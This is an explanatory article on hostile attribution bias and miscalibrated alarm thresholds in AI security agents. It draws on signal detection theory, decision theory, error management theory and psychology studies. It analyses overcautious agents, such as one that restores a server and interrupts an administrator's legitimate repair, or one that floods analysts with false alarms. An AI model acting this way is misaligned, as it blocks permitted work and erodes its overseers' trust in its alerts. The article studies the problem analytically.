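# Hostile attribution and miscalibrated alarm thresholds in AI agents trained for security work

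## What counts as seeing hostility that is not there

Organisations now use AI systems for much of their computer security work. The systems sort alerts, screen messages and web requests, and learn to defend simulated networks against intruders. Most of what they examine is harmless, but plenty of harmless activity looks like an attack. Psychologists use *hostile attribution* to mean judging that someone intended harm by an ambiguous act, and they call it a bias when the judgement is more hostile than the evidence warrants. An AI agent might show this bias. It might also read the evidence correctly but raise the alarm too readily because its training penalised a missed attack far more than a false alarm, and an outside observer can easily confuse the two.

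### One login and three kinds of agent

Suppose an administrator logs in at 3 a.m. from a laptop that is not in the company's records and copies a customer database. A thief with her password would do this, but so might the administrator if she is on call, has a replacement laptop and wants a backup before an emergency repair. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation's 26 attack types include all three elements of this example: production tools used at night, an account on an unknown device, and whole-table reads of a user database (by a service rather than a person). Canale also added harmless look-alikes, including incident response, nightly backups and new software, reasoning that real false positives come from legitimate work that resembles an attack.

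An *anomaly detector* compares an event with a record of what is normal. Canale's version learns baselines for people, devices and services over twelve hours, then flags new pairings, volumes far from the average, and activity at an hour the person has almost never worked. None of these checks measures intent. The 3 a.m. login could easily raise three flags. A later stage combines the signals into a risk score r for the person, which starts at zero and rises with each signal by the rule r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w is the signal's weight. With an illustrative weight of 0.4 for each of the three signals, the score rises to 0.40, 0.64 and then 0.78, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. The rule treats the signals as independent evidence, but an emergency repair would explain all three, so the same innocent event raises the score three times.

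A *language-model triage agent* then decides whether to close each alert or pass it to a human analyst. In Canale's pipeline, the model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context about the people and machines involved, and it returns a verdict with a confidence. A verdict of "benign" at confidence 0.7 or more closes the alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents that start from a single alert and search the logs for evidence before deciding (a SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks). With the right records, such an agent could find out whether the administrator was on call. Tsegai and colleagues call an alert like hers a "benign trigger", meaning that the detection rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern and only local context shows that the activity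 was legitimate. A wrong closure is hard to undo because a closed alert may get no further review.

A *cyber-defence agent* acts on the network itself, and its designers usually train it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for what follows. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely.

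Much of this research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which a "blue" agent defends a simulated network against a "red" attacker while "green" agents play the ordinary users. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the green agents' activity produces false positives for the defender. The blue agent can do nothing, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious files, restore a machine to a known good state, or set up a decoy. In a real network, an agent with these options might respond to the 3 a.m. copy by restoring the database server, cutting off the administrator halfway through her repair.

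Only the penalties discourage this. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) lists those of the second challenge: 0.1 per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server, 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 for restoring a machine. The penalty for a restoration therefore equals the penalty for leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten turns, and is a tenth of the penalty for one turn of disruption at the operational server. Such an agent's alarm level emerges in training from these penalties; nobody sets it directly. The fourth challenge penalizes disruption more directly. Its defenders take a penalty when the green users cannot use the network's resources, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025).

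### Errors, thresholds and calibration

If the administrator was doing her job, an alarm over her login is a *false alarm*, or false positive. If a thief logged in with her password and the agent raised no alarm, that is a *miss*, or false negative. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the agent treats as attacks, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it treats as harmless.

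Both rates depend on the *threshold*, the estimated probability of attack above which an agent raises an alarm or acts. Canale's rule of closing alerts rated "benign at 0.7" implies a threshold of 30%. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, the pipeline closes alerts with up to a 30% chance of being attacks. A stricter variant that closes alerts only at 0.9 lowers that maximum to 10%. A *guard model*, a classifier that screens another AI system's inputs or outputs for attacks or harmful content, also needs a threshold.

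The *base rate* is the share of all events that are attacks. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues it was 225 out of 1,247 alerts, or 18%. It is much lower in working security centres, where, according to the same paper, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. A threshold that suits the test may therefore be wrong for a security centre. *Threshold miscalibration* means that an agent's threshold does not fit the base rate and the consequences of errors in the place where it works.

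*Calibration* without the qualifier refers to the estimates themselves. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 occur about 80% of the time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes security detectors' confidence scores as usually miscalibrated and unrelated to the consequences of a wrong decision. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can fail to distinguish attacks from harmless logins. It could, for example, give every one of the 1,247 alerts an 18% chance of being an attack.

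### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, splits a judge's performance into two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d', measures how well the judge tells attacks from harmless events. The *criterion*, c, measures how ready the judge is to say "attack", and negative values mean a readier judge. Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of attacks caught, and the false-alarm rate FA:

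d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share p of the area under the bell curve lies below z(p), which is measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

An agent that catches 90% of attacks and raises the alarm on 20% of harmless events has a d' of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.12, and a c of −½(1.28 − 0.84), or about −0.22. We can picture its suspicion as two bell curves, one for harmless events and one for attacks, with centres 2.12 standard deviations apart. An unbiased judge would set the alarm threshold midway between them, 1.06 standard deviations above the harmless centre. This agent sets it at 0.84, which is 0.22 closer to the harmless centre.

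A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool only when it should. The models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

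AI models that judge danger can also be heavily biased against raising an alarm. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, examined a model that grades earthquake damage from photographs. The model flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings and none of the safer ones. A false-alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This gave a d' of 1.52, which means the model distinguished the buildings reasonably well, and a c of +1.35, which reflects how rarely it flagged any.

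### Three faults behind the same false alarm

Return to the administrator, with some invented numbers. Suppose that when on-call staff do what she did, it turns out to be an attack 2% of the time, and that the company's real costs justify an alarm at 10%. No alarm is due. Three agents raise one anyway:

- Agent A puts the chance of attack at 20%. Its estimate of hostility is too high, which is hostile attribution bias in the proper sense.
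- Agent B puts the chance correctly at 2%, but acts on anything above 1%. Its threshold is too low for the real costs and base rate.
- Agent C has the right threshold but no access to the on-call rota. Among all 3 a.m. copies from unlisted laptops, on call or not, 12% are attacks, so it says 12%. That is a fair estimate given what it has to go on. It cannot tell the administrator from the thief.

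Each agent needs a different fix. Agent A needs its scores corrected, agent B needs a higher threshold, and agent C needs the rota. Raising agent C's threshold instead would prevent this alarm but also let real thieves through.

Each agent adds one false alarm to the day's count, so the count can't be used to tell them apart. It is also a poor measure of how alarm-prone an agent is, because it changes with the base rate and the volume of traffic. On the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, the agent from the worked example, with its 90% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate, would catch about 203 attacks and raise about 204 false alarms, so roughly half its alarms would be real. On 10,000 events that included ten attacks, it would catch nine and raise 1,998 false alarms, although its d' and c would be the same.

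Hits and false alarms together are more informative, since a low d' suggests agent C's problem, but they cannot separate A from B. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, showed why by simulating a visual illusion in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Their simulated observers sorted 5 cm and 7 cm lines into short and long with a fixed cut-off at 6 cm, and the tails changed the apparent length by 13%. This changed c but not d', even though the cut-off stayed the same. When they moved the cut-off and left the apparent lengths alone, they got similar values. Likewise, an agent that overrates the suspiciousness of every event by the same amount produces the same hits and false alarms as an agent with a lower threshold.

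A selective distortion makes this worse. Witt and colleagues note that a bias affecting only one of the two groups shows up in d', the measure of discrimination. An agent that overrated harmless ambiguous events but rated real attacks correctly would then seem poor at telling the two apart, although its actual fault is hostile attribution.

Zhou added a pattern associated with fear to the internal activity of a model that grades building damage from pictures, and the share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. Most of the change was in the criterion, c, which fell by 1.52, while sensitivity, d', fell by 0.49. Zhou interprets this as a shift in the decision criterion. But applying the pattern only at the perception stage, before the model reasons about the grade, reproduced 94.4% of the effect. That would also fit a model that had begun to read more damage into the pictures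 while keeping the same standard for calling a building unsafe.

Telling the faults apart requires measuring the estimate and the decision separately. To measure the estimate, one compares the agent's stated probabilities with the known outcomes of many events. If the agent gave each of a group of events a 20% chance of being an attack and only 2% of them were, its estimate is inflated. This method requires informative probabilities, which some agents don't give. The triage models that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

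To measure the threshold, an evaluator finds the probability at which the agent switches from closing to alarming and compares it with the costs and base rate of the workplace. If the agent gives no usable probability, the evaluator can grade the evidence independently instead. Dong and colleagues did this for 44 open models with simple physical problems, such as whether to run a humidifier in a dry room. They used a fixed rule to score how much each action would help, then plotted how often a model answered yes against that score. The slope of the curve measured the model's sensitivity, and the score at which it answered yes half the time was its criterion. They preferred this criterion to the ordinary c because c depends on a benchmark's mix of examples and so can't be compared between benchmarks. The crossing point still combines the model's estimate with its threshold, for the reason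 Witt and colleagues give.

Discrimination is best tested with matched cases. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) took web requests that exploit known software flaws and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability, escalated 37% of these harmless versions for closer examination. Since they contained no attack, much of the suspicion must have come from the shape of the request. Jev also escalated all nine exploits published after its release, which suggests that it could tell attacks from harmless requests to some degree, though nine is a small sample.

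### When a low threshold is right

A high rate of false alarms is not in itself a fault. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues this using the body's defences. Suppose fleeing from a noise burns 100 calories, a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, and fleeing gives complete protection. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and perfectly normal. That figure holds only for noises right at the 1% threshold, and it falls when the signs of a lion are clearer. Even so, an animal with accurate beliefs and sensible habits will often flee when there is no lion.

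Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, distinguish mistaken beliefs from mistaken choices. Their example is a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs one dollar. Someone who knows these odds exactly should accept, even though they will nearly always lose a dollar. The choice looks mistaken only in hindsight, and the belief behind it was accurate.

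Agent B may therefore have made no error. If checking a login costs a company a hundredth of what a stolen database would, and the check would prevent the whole loss, then Agent B's 1% threshold is correct, and so is its alarm over an administrator with a 2% chance of being a thief. Agent A would still be in error at the same company because its estimate is ten times too high, even though its alarm would happen to be justified.

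## Theory: how costs and base rates set the alarm threshold

Agent B's 1% threshold was right or wrong depending on what its errors cost the company, and decision theory gives a formula for this. Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The alarm is cheaper when

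(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, the figure that *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* applies to security alerts. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so that ratio can be calculated from any given threshold. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad. Canale's pipeline, which closes alerts rated benign at 0.7, suits a company where a miss costs about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm.

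Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. C_FP is then the extra cost of raising an alarm rather than staying silent when the event is harmless, and C_FN is the extra cost of staying silent rather than raising an alarm when the event is an attack. For example, Nesse's animal uses 100 calories to flee even when there is a lion, so the extra cost of a miss is 9,900 calories and the threshold is 100 / (100 + 9,900), or 1%. Elkan adds that both extra costs must be positive. If a false alarm costs no more than correctly staying silent, the best policy is to raise the alarm every time, so training that doesn't penalize false alarms rewards an agent for treating everything as hostile.

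Costs can also differ from one event to the next. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, refusing an honest customer costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a thief is worth 20 dollars. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a 100-dollar purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a 10,000-dollar purchase when it is above about 2%. A security agent that guards both laptops and customer databases has the same reason to use more than one threshold.

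### The same rule on the scale of evidence

Many detectors produce a score for how suspicious an event looks, without turning it into a probability. Signal detection theory handles this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often attacks produce a given piece of evidence than harmless events do. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand are b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. In terms of odds, the cost rule is to raise the alarm when they exceed C_FP / C_FN. Putting the two together, the agent should raise the alarm when

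likelihood ratio > [(1 − b) / b] × (C_FP / C_FN).

Green and Swets set out the standard theory in a 1966 textbook, and Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, used this rule to analyse animal defences. The right-hand side usually goes by the name β. When the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from their midpoint is e^(d'c), so the best criterion is

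c = ln(β) / d'.

Suppose an agent has a d' of 2, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If half of all events are hostile, β is 1 × 0.1, and dividing its logarithm, −2.30, by d' gives a best criterion of −1.15. The agent catches 98% of attacks and raises the alarm on 56% of harmless events, but this policy still minimizes expected harm. If one event in 1,000 is hostile, β is 999 × 0.1, or 99.9, and the best criterion is +2.30. The agent then catches only 10% of attacks and raises the alarm on 0.05% of harmless events.

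If the agent is trained in the first setting and moved to the second with the same criterion, it will raise about 570 false alarms for each real one. An event at its threshold has a 9.1% chance of being an attack in the first setting but only a 0.01% chance in the second. The table gives the results for a million events that include 1,000 attacks, with costs in units of one false alarm.

| Policy | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total cost |
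|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion kept at −1.15 | 984 | about 560,000 | about 560,000 |
| Best criterion, +2.30 | 96 | about 480 | about 9,500 |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

With the misplaced criterion, the agent is far worse than no agent. But even the best criterion reduces losses by only about 5% compared with switching the agent off, because an agent with this sensitivity cannot pick out such rare attacks without too many false alarms. Better evidence would help much more. With a d' of 4, the best criterion is +1.15, and the agent would catch about 800 of the 1,000 attacks with about 810 false alarms. Nesse makes the general point that more information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety.

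### The base-rate fallacy

People often judge a detector by its hit rate and false-alarm rate and forget how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about a hundred to one.

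Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches all 20 records needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The hit rate matters much less, because at the stricter false-alarm rate, lowering the hit rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

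*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites more recent figures that are no more favourable, from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Detection rules had already filtered these alerts, yet 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. If the agent with a d' of 2 triaged them at the same tenfold cost ratio, its best criterion would be about +3.45 and it would catch fewer than 1% of the attacks.

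Ignoring the base rate can by itself produce hostile attribution. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, imagine an airport guard who estimates that 99% of active terrorists, and 20% of peaceable people, wear clothing that makes them seem Muslim. The clothing is then about five times as common among terrorists as among peaceable people. A guard who considers only this ratio overestimates hostility, as agent A does, and will search every passenger who wears the clothing. Even if one person in ten were a terrorist, which McKay and Efferson call a radical overestimate, a passenger dressed this way would be nearly twice as likely to be harmless as to be a terrorist.

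### Correcting a probability for rarer attacks

Training data can build this error into an AI system. Some learning methods work badly when one class is rare. Elkan mentions a decision-tree method that often reduces its tree to a single rule, "everything is harmless", when attacks are scarce. Developers therefore often balance the data by discarding harmless examples or duplicating attacks. But a system trained on balanced data learns probabilities that are right only where half of all events are attacks.

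Elkan proved a formula for converting them. If p is the probability learned at base rate b, and b′ is the base rate where the system will work, the corrected probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. For a system trained on balanced data, the corrected odds are the system's odds multiplied by b′ / (1 − b′). If the system gives an event a 90% chance of being an attack, its odds are 9 to 1. Where one event in 1,000 is an attack, the corrected odds are 9/999, a probability of 0.9%. This is well below the 9.1% threshold, so the system should not raise an alarm. The uncorrected probability would have to reach 99.0% to justify one.

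The correction assumes that the original probabilities were right for the training data. It also assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same in deployment as in training, and that only their proportions differ. But attackers change their methods, and one company's routine traffic can look odd at another. The formula corrects only the error caused by the change in how common attacks are.

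Elkan also showed that changing the mix of training data can, in principle, stand in for changing the costs. To make a system that decides at 50% behave as if its threshold were 9.1%, a developer keeps a tenth of the harmless examples. A developer who changes both the mix and the costs can easily overshoot. Balancing a data set in which one event in 1,000 is an attack has the same effect as making a miss 999 times as costly as a false alarm. Adding a tenfold penalty for misses raises the ratio to 9,990 and lowers the threshold to 0.01%, the same threshold the agent in the worked example reached when it moved to its second setting. Elkan advised training on the data as they come, then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

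Language models often give no usable probability to correct, but researchers can still move their criterion. Dong and colleagues did this by steering, or adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On the tool-calling test When2Call, steering moved Mistral-24B's criterion from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of examples on which it called the tool from 37% to 55%. They also trained such a shift into the weights of four models, with no significant change in sensitivity. An alarm threshold that suits one workplace therefore does not have to be permanent.

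### Error management and the smoke detector

Evolutionary psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain human judgement. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, begin with fire alarms, which engineers bias towards false alarms because a missed fire does more harm. They propose that where one kind of error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, people should have evolved to err towards the less harmful kind, even if they make more errors overall. The same logic would favour suspicion wherever failing to notice an enemy did more harm than a needless quarrel.

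Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. They predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed opportunity used to harm men more than a rejection, and that women would underestimate men's commitment. In a survey of 217 students, women did rate men as more inclined to avoid commitment than men did (4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale). Men saw more sexual interest in everyday behaviour than women did (3.70 against 3.39). But they saw about as much of it in men's behaviour as in women's, which a bias that evolved to stop men missing partners doesn't explain.

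Nesse's smoke-detector principle applies to responses, not beliefs. In the 2005 article, Nesse applies it to an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000, so the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 1,000. For noises at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights will be false alarms.

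Suppose predators make one in 1,000 of the noises an impala hears, and missing a predator costs 999 times as much as running from a harmless noise. The difference in costs exactly offsets the rarity of predators, so β is 1 and the best criterion is 0. An impala with a d' of 2 then runs from 84% of predators and 16% of harmless noises, or about 188 false alarms for each predator it runs from. A company with the same cost ratio should accept the same ratio of false alarms. Even 570 to 1 would be acceptable if a miss cost 9,990 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio was a mistake in the worked example because a miss there cost only ten times as much.

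### Caution without a biased belief

Haselton and Buss argued from the costs of errors that people make biased inferences about others. McKay and Efferson replied that these costs justify a bias in behaviour, which is separate from a bias in belief. They calculated that a belief justifies the cautious choice if its strength exceeds 1 / (1 + z), the threshold from the start of this section, where z is the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the lesser one. The threshold falls quickly at first, from 50% when the costs are equal to 33% when one is double the other and 9.1% when one is ten times the other. A moderate difference in costs is enough to make someone with perfectly accurate beliefs behave very cautiously. McKay and Efferson note that if error management theory amounts only to this, it follows directly from ordinary expected-utility theory.

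Like agents A and B, people can be equally cautious for different reasons. McKay and Efferson list three: they may think danger is more likely, think a miss is worse, or be more certain that the two kinds of error are not equally bad. A large change in one of these can hide an opposite change in another.

All else equal, an accurate estimate with the right threshold does at least as well as a distorted one, so a biased belief can be useful only if something prevents accurate ones. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate inference might be too demanding for the brain. In their example, an accurate estimate of when an approaching object will arrive is best, but if errors are unavoidable, it is usually better to expect the object too early than too late. Johnson and colleagues (2013) argue that bias can be useful when nobody can know the true probabilities precisely, which is nearly always.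 That does not seem to follow, since a decision-maker who is unsure whether the chance is 1% or 3% can act on an average of the two without distorting anything.

A bias that evolved under old conditions could also persist under new ones. Efferson and colleagues modelled people who unknowingly misread some harmless signals as dangerous and also learned from one another's choices. These people's beliefs moved steadily away from the truth only when the bias was strong; a weaker bias still distorted their beliefs, but they usually moved toward the truth. In the researchers' experiment, a prompt meant to trigger people's tendency to see agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices.

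AI training can also impose a constraint. Suppose a classifier raises the alarm whenever its output passes 50%, and its developers keep that cut-off but penalise misses ten times as heavily as false alarms. Training can then lower the true probability at which the alarm is raised only by inflating the output. With a standard loss function, an event whose true probability is p ideally gets an output of 10p / (10p + 1 − p). An event with a 9.1% chance of being an attack gets an output of 50%, as intended. The administrator's login, with a true chance of 2%, gets 17%. Read as a probability, that is close to agent A's estimate of 20%, although the developers wanted only agent B's readiness to act. If they had lowered the cut-off instead, the output could have stayed accurate.

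### When alarms compete for attention

So far we have assumed that every false alarm does the same harm, whether it is the first of the day or the thousandth. Biologists sometimes drop this assumption for animals. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) starts with fixed payoffs for fleeing and staying, then considers what happens when an animal's energy reserves run down.

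Analysts' attention is the limited resource in a security centre. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models the centre's useful output as the share of alarms that are real, multiplied by the number of alarms or the number analysts can investigate, whichever is smaller. Once alarms exceed analysts' capacity, useful output levels off if the share of real alarms stays fixed, and declines only if that share falls. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the share, because each added alarm rests on weaker evidence than those before it.

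Suppose the million events of the worked example arrive in one day and the analysts can investigate 1,000 alarms. With the criterion at +2.30, they investigate all 576 alarms and find 96 attacks. With the criterion at −1.15, there are about 560,000 alarms. If the analysts investigate them in order of arrival, the 1,000 they reach will contain about two attacks. They will miss nearly 1,000 others, even though the low threshold was meant to prevent misses.

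Analysts could avoid most of this by starting with the strongest alarms, but they have to decide before all of the day's alarms have arrived. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded activity through a group of five detectors limited to ten alerts in a rolling window. Four of the five agreed on the two alerts that pointed to an attack, but both were cut off because earlier alerts had already filled the queue. Raising the limit recovered them. Both alerts came from a single episode, which the paper presents as a counterexample, with no claim about how often this happens. On another data set, a limit of ten kept both attack campaigns, but lowering it to five lost them.

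Once the queue is full, the cost of a false alarm includes the expected cost of displacing another alarm. At the best criterion in the worked example, 17% of alarms are real and a miss costs 10 units, so displacing one alarm costs an expected 1.7 units. That is more than the formula's 1 unit for a false alarm. The threshold should therefore rise as the queue fills. An attacker can also fill the queue deliberately. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) models operators who face both real attacks and feints. It proposes highlighting some alerts for careful inspection and leaving the rest uninspected, because alerts usually far outnumber the people available to inspect them.

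Analysts may also stop believing the alarms. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system long before half of its alarms were false. Ignoring an alarm about a real attack has the same effect as missing the attack, so if analysts ignore nine alarms in ten, an agent with a 98% hit rate protects the company about as well as one with a 10% hit rate. In the worked example, the suspicious agent would then be no more useful than the cautious one, while raising nearly a thousand times as many alarms.

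Another common response is to narrow the rule that caused the false alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran searched nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, for exclusions, which are clauses that stop a rule from firing in particular circumstances. One rule, for example, watches for programs that read the part of Windows memory from which passwords can be stolen. A maintainer fixed some of its false alarms by adding a line that exempts a standard Windows program. Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Among the exclusions that depended on a file's location or name, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% by choosing the right filename. The figures suggest that an exclusion added to fix a false alarm can cause missed attacks for years,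 although they cover public rules and don't show what any one company runs.

### Learning only from the flagged cases

Maintainers rarely get evidence that an exclusion was a mistake, because an excluded event creates no alert to investigate. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), the learner finds out the right answer only when it predicts 1. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) marks each missing answer with a star in the learner's history. Spam filtering is a common example, and alert triage is similar. When an agent escalates an alert, an analyst investigates and may find out whether it was an attack, but when the agent closes the alert, usually nobody finds out.

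Under these conditions, an agent can correct a threshold that is too low, because it sees all its false alarms, but a threshold that is too high tends to stay. Suppose the agent at +2.30 knows the formula for the best criterion but estimates the base rate from its own record, counting every closed event as harmless. It has found 96 attacks in a million events, so it puts the base rate at about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The formula now gives a criterion of about +3.47. In the next million events the agent will catch about seven attacks, which will make attacks seem rarer still. Its record will look better each time, because it raises fewer false alarms and doesn't see the attacks it misses.

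Feedback can be one-sided in the other direction when the alarm triggers a defence. An agent that restores a server at the first sign of trouble may never learn whether an attack was under way, just as an animal that always runs never learns whether there was a predator. If nothing bad follows, the restoration may seem to have worked, so a threshold that is too low can persist. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) describes a related difficulty for systems that pass dangerous cases to someone else. The better such a system works, the fewer labelled disasters it produces, so its developers have to get training examples from history, simulation or other systems' failures.

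*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner with one-sided feedback can still succeed, even without random choices, on any problem that is learnable in the easiest version of the standard setting, where the learner sees every answer. Real attacks are less orderly than that version assumes. In practice, a company can have analysts investigate a random sample of the events its agent closed. In the worked example, a sample of 10,000 closed events would contain about nine missed attacks, enough to show that the agent's estimate of the base rate was far too low. If each check costs as much as a false alarm, the sample would cost 10,000 units, slightly more than the total cost of the agent's errors over the same million events. A company might reasonably pay that once to set the threshold, but could hardly do so every day.

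## Experiments on people: hostile attribution and trained suspicion

Decision theory can identify the best threshold given how bad each kind of error is, but only experiments can show what thresholds people actually use. Psychologists have studied this for more than forty years, first in aggressive children and later in police officers, who, like security agents, often have to decide whether ambiguous behaviour is a threat.

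### Measuring hostile attribution

In 1980 Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo, who usually get the credit for the term *hostile attribution bias*, reported that the more aggressive boys in a treatment centre saw more hostility in photographs of people's expressions, even when the meaning was clear. In the same year Kenneth Dodge played boys working on a puzzle a recording of an unseen boy apparently spoiling it. The boy's voice made his motive sound hostile, kind or unclear. Aggressive boys and other boys reacted alike when the motive was clear. When it was unclear, the aggressive boys reacted as if he had meant harm and the others as if he had not.

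Most later studies use stories. Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, asked children to imagine walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps them from behind into a puddle. The children said whether the bump was an accident or on purpose, then chose a response, such as ignoring it, cleaning up or pushing the other child over. Asking both questions separates the child's estimate of intent from the decision about how to respond.

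The separation follows Crick and Dodge's 1994 theory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list its six steps in *Association between free thyroxine and aggression*: take in the cues, interpret them, settle on a goal, think of possible responses, choose one and carry it out. Hostile attribution happens at the second step and a threshold for acting belongs to the fifth, so two children can interpret the puddle the same way and still behave differently.

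The wording of the question matters too. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* first asked children why the character had caused the harm, and offered a choice of motives only if the answer was unclear. It coded 15% of the answers as hostile. A Brazilian study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, asked whether the character was mean, and found hostile attribution in just over two-thirds of the four-year-olds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of children, but the Brazilian researchers suspected that their closed question had raised the rate.

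A common instrument for adults is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ). It has 15 short stories about unpleasant events, of which five are deliberate, five are accidental and five are unclear, such as walking past a group of teenagers and hearing them laugh. Respondents rate the other person's intent, their own anger and how much they blame the other person. They also explain in their own words why the other person did it and how they would respond themselves, and trained raters score these answers for hostility and aggression. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) found that two raters' hostility scores correlated at about 0.87 and that a fine-tuned language model could take over the scoring.

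The deliberate and accidental stories serve as a check on the unclear ones. In the data that Lyu and colleagues used for testing, 43 people with brain injuries had an average hostility score of 1.97 on the unclear stories, compared with 1.69 for 43 healthy people. The gap was smaller for accidents (0.18) and smallest for deliberate acts (0.07, not statistically significant), so the extra suspicion was greatest where the evidence of intent was weakest. *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too* reports a similar result in adolescents, who judged positive, ambiguous and negative comments in three tones of voice. The more aggressive adolescents read more hostility into ambiguous comments spoken in a neutral voice.

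This design would work equally well for an AI agent. An evaluator could mix ambiguous events with known attacks and known harmless events. An agent that scores all three kinds too high needs a general correction to its scores, while one that scores only the ambiguous events too high has a narrower fault that a general correction would hide.

### How strong is the link with aggression?

In 2002 Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies of 6,017 children and found that aggressive children made more hostile attributions than others, with a Cohen's d of 0.35. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is different from the sensitivity d'. In 2019 Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, in *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, extended the analysis to 111 studies and 29,272 children and found a d of 0.33, with a 95% confidence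 interval of 0.28 to 0.39.

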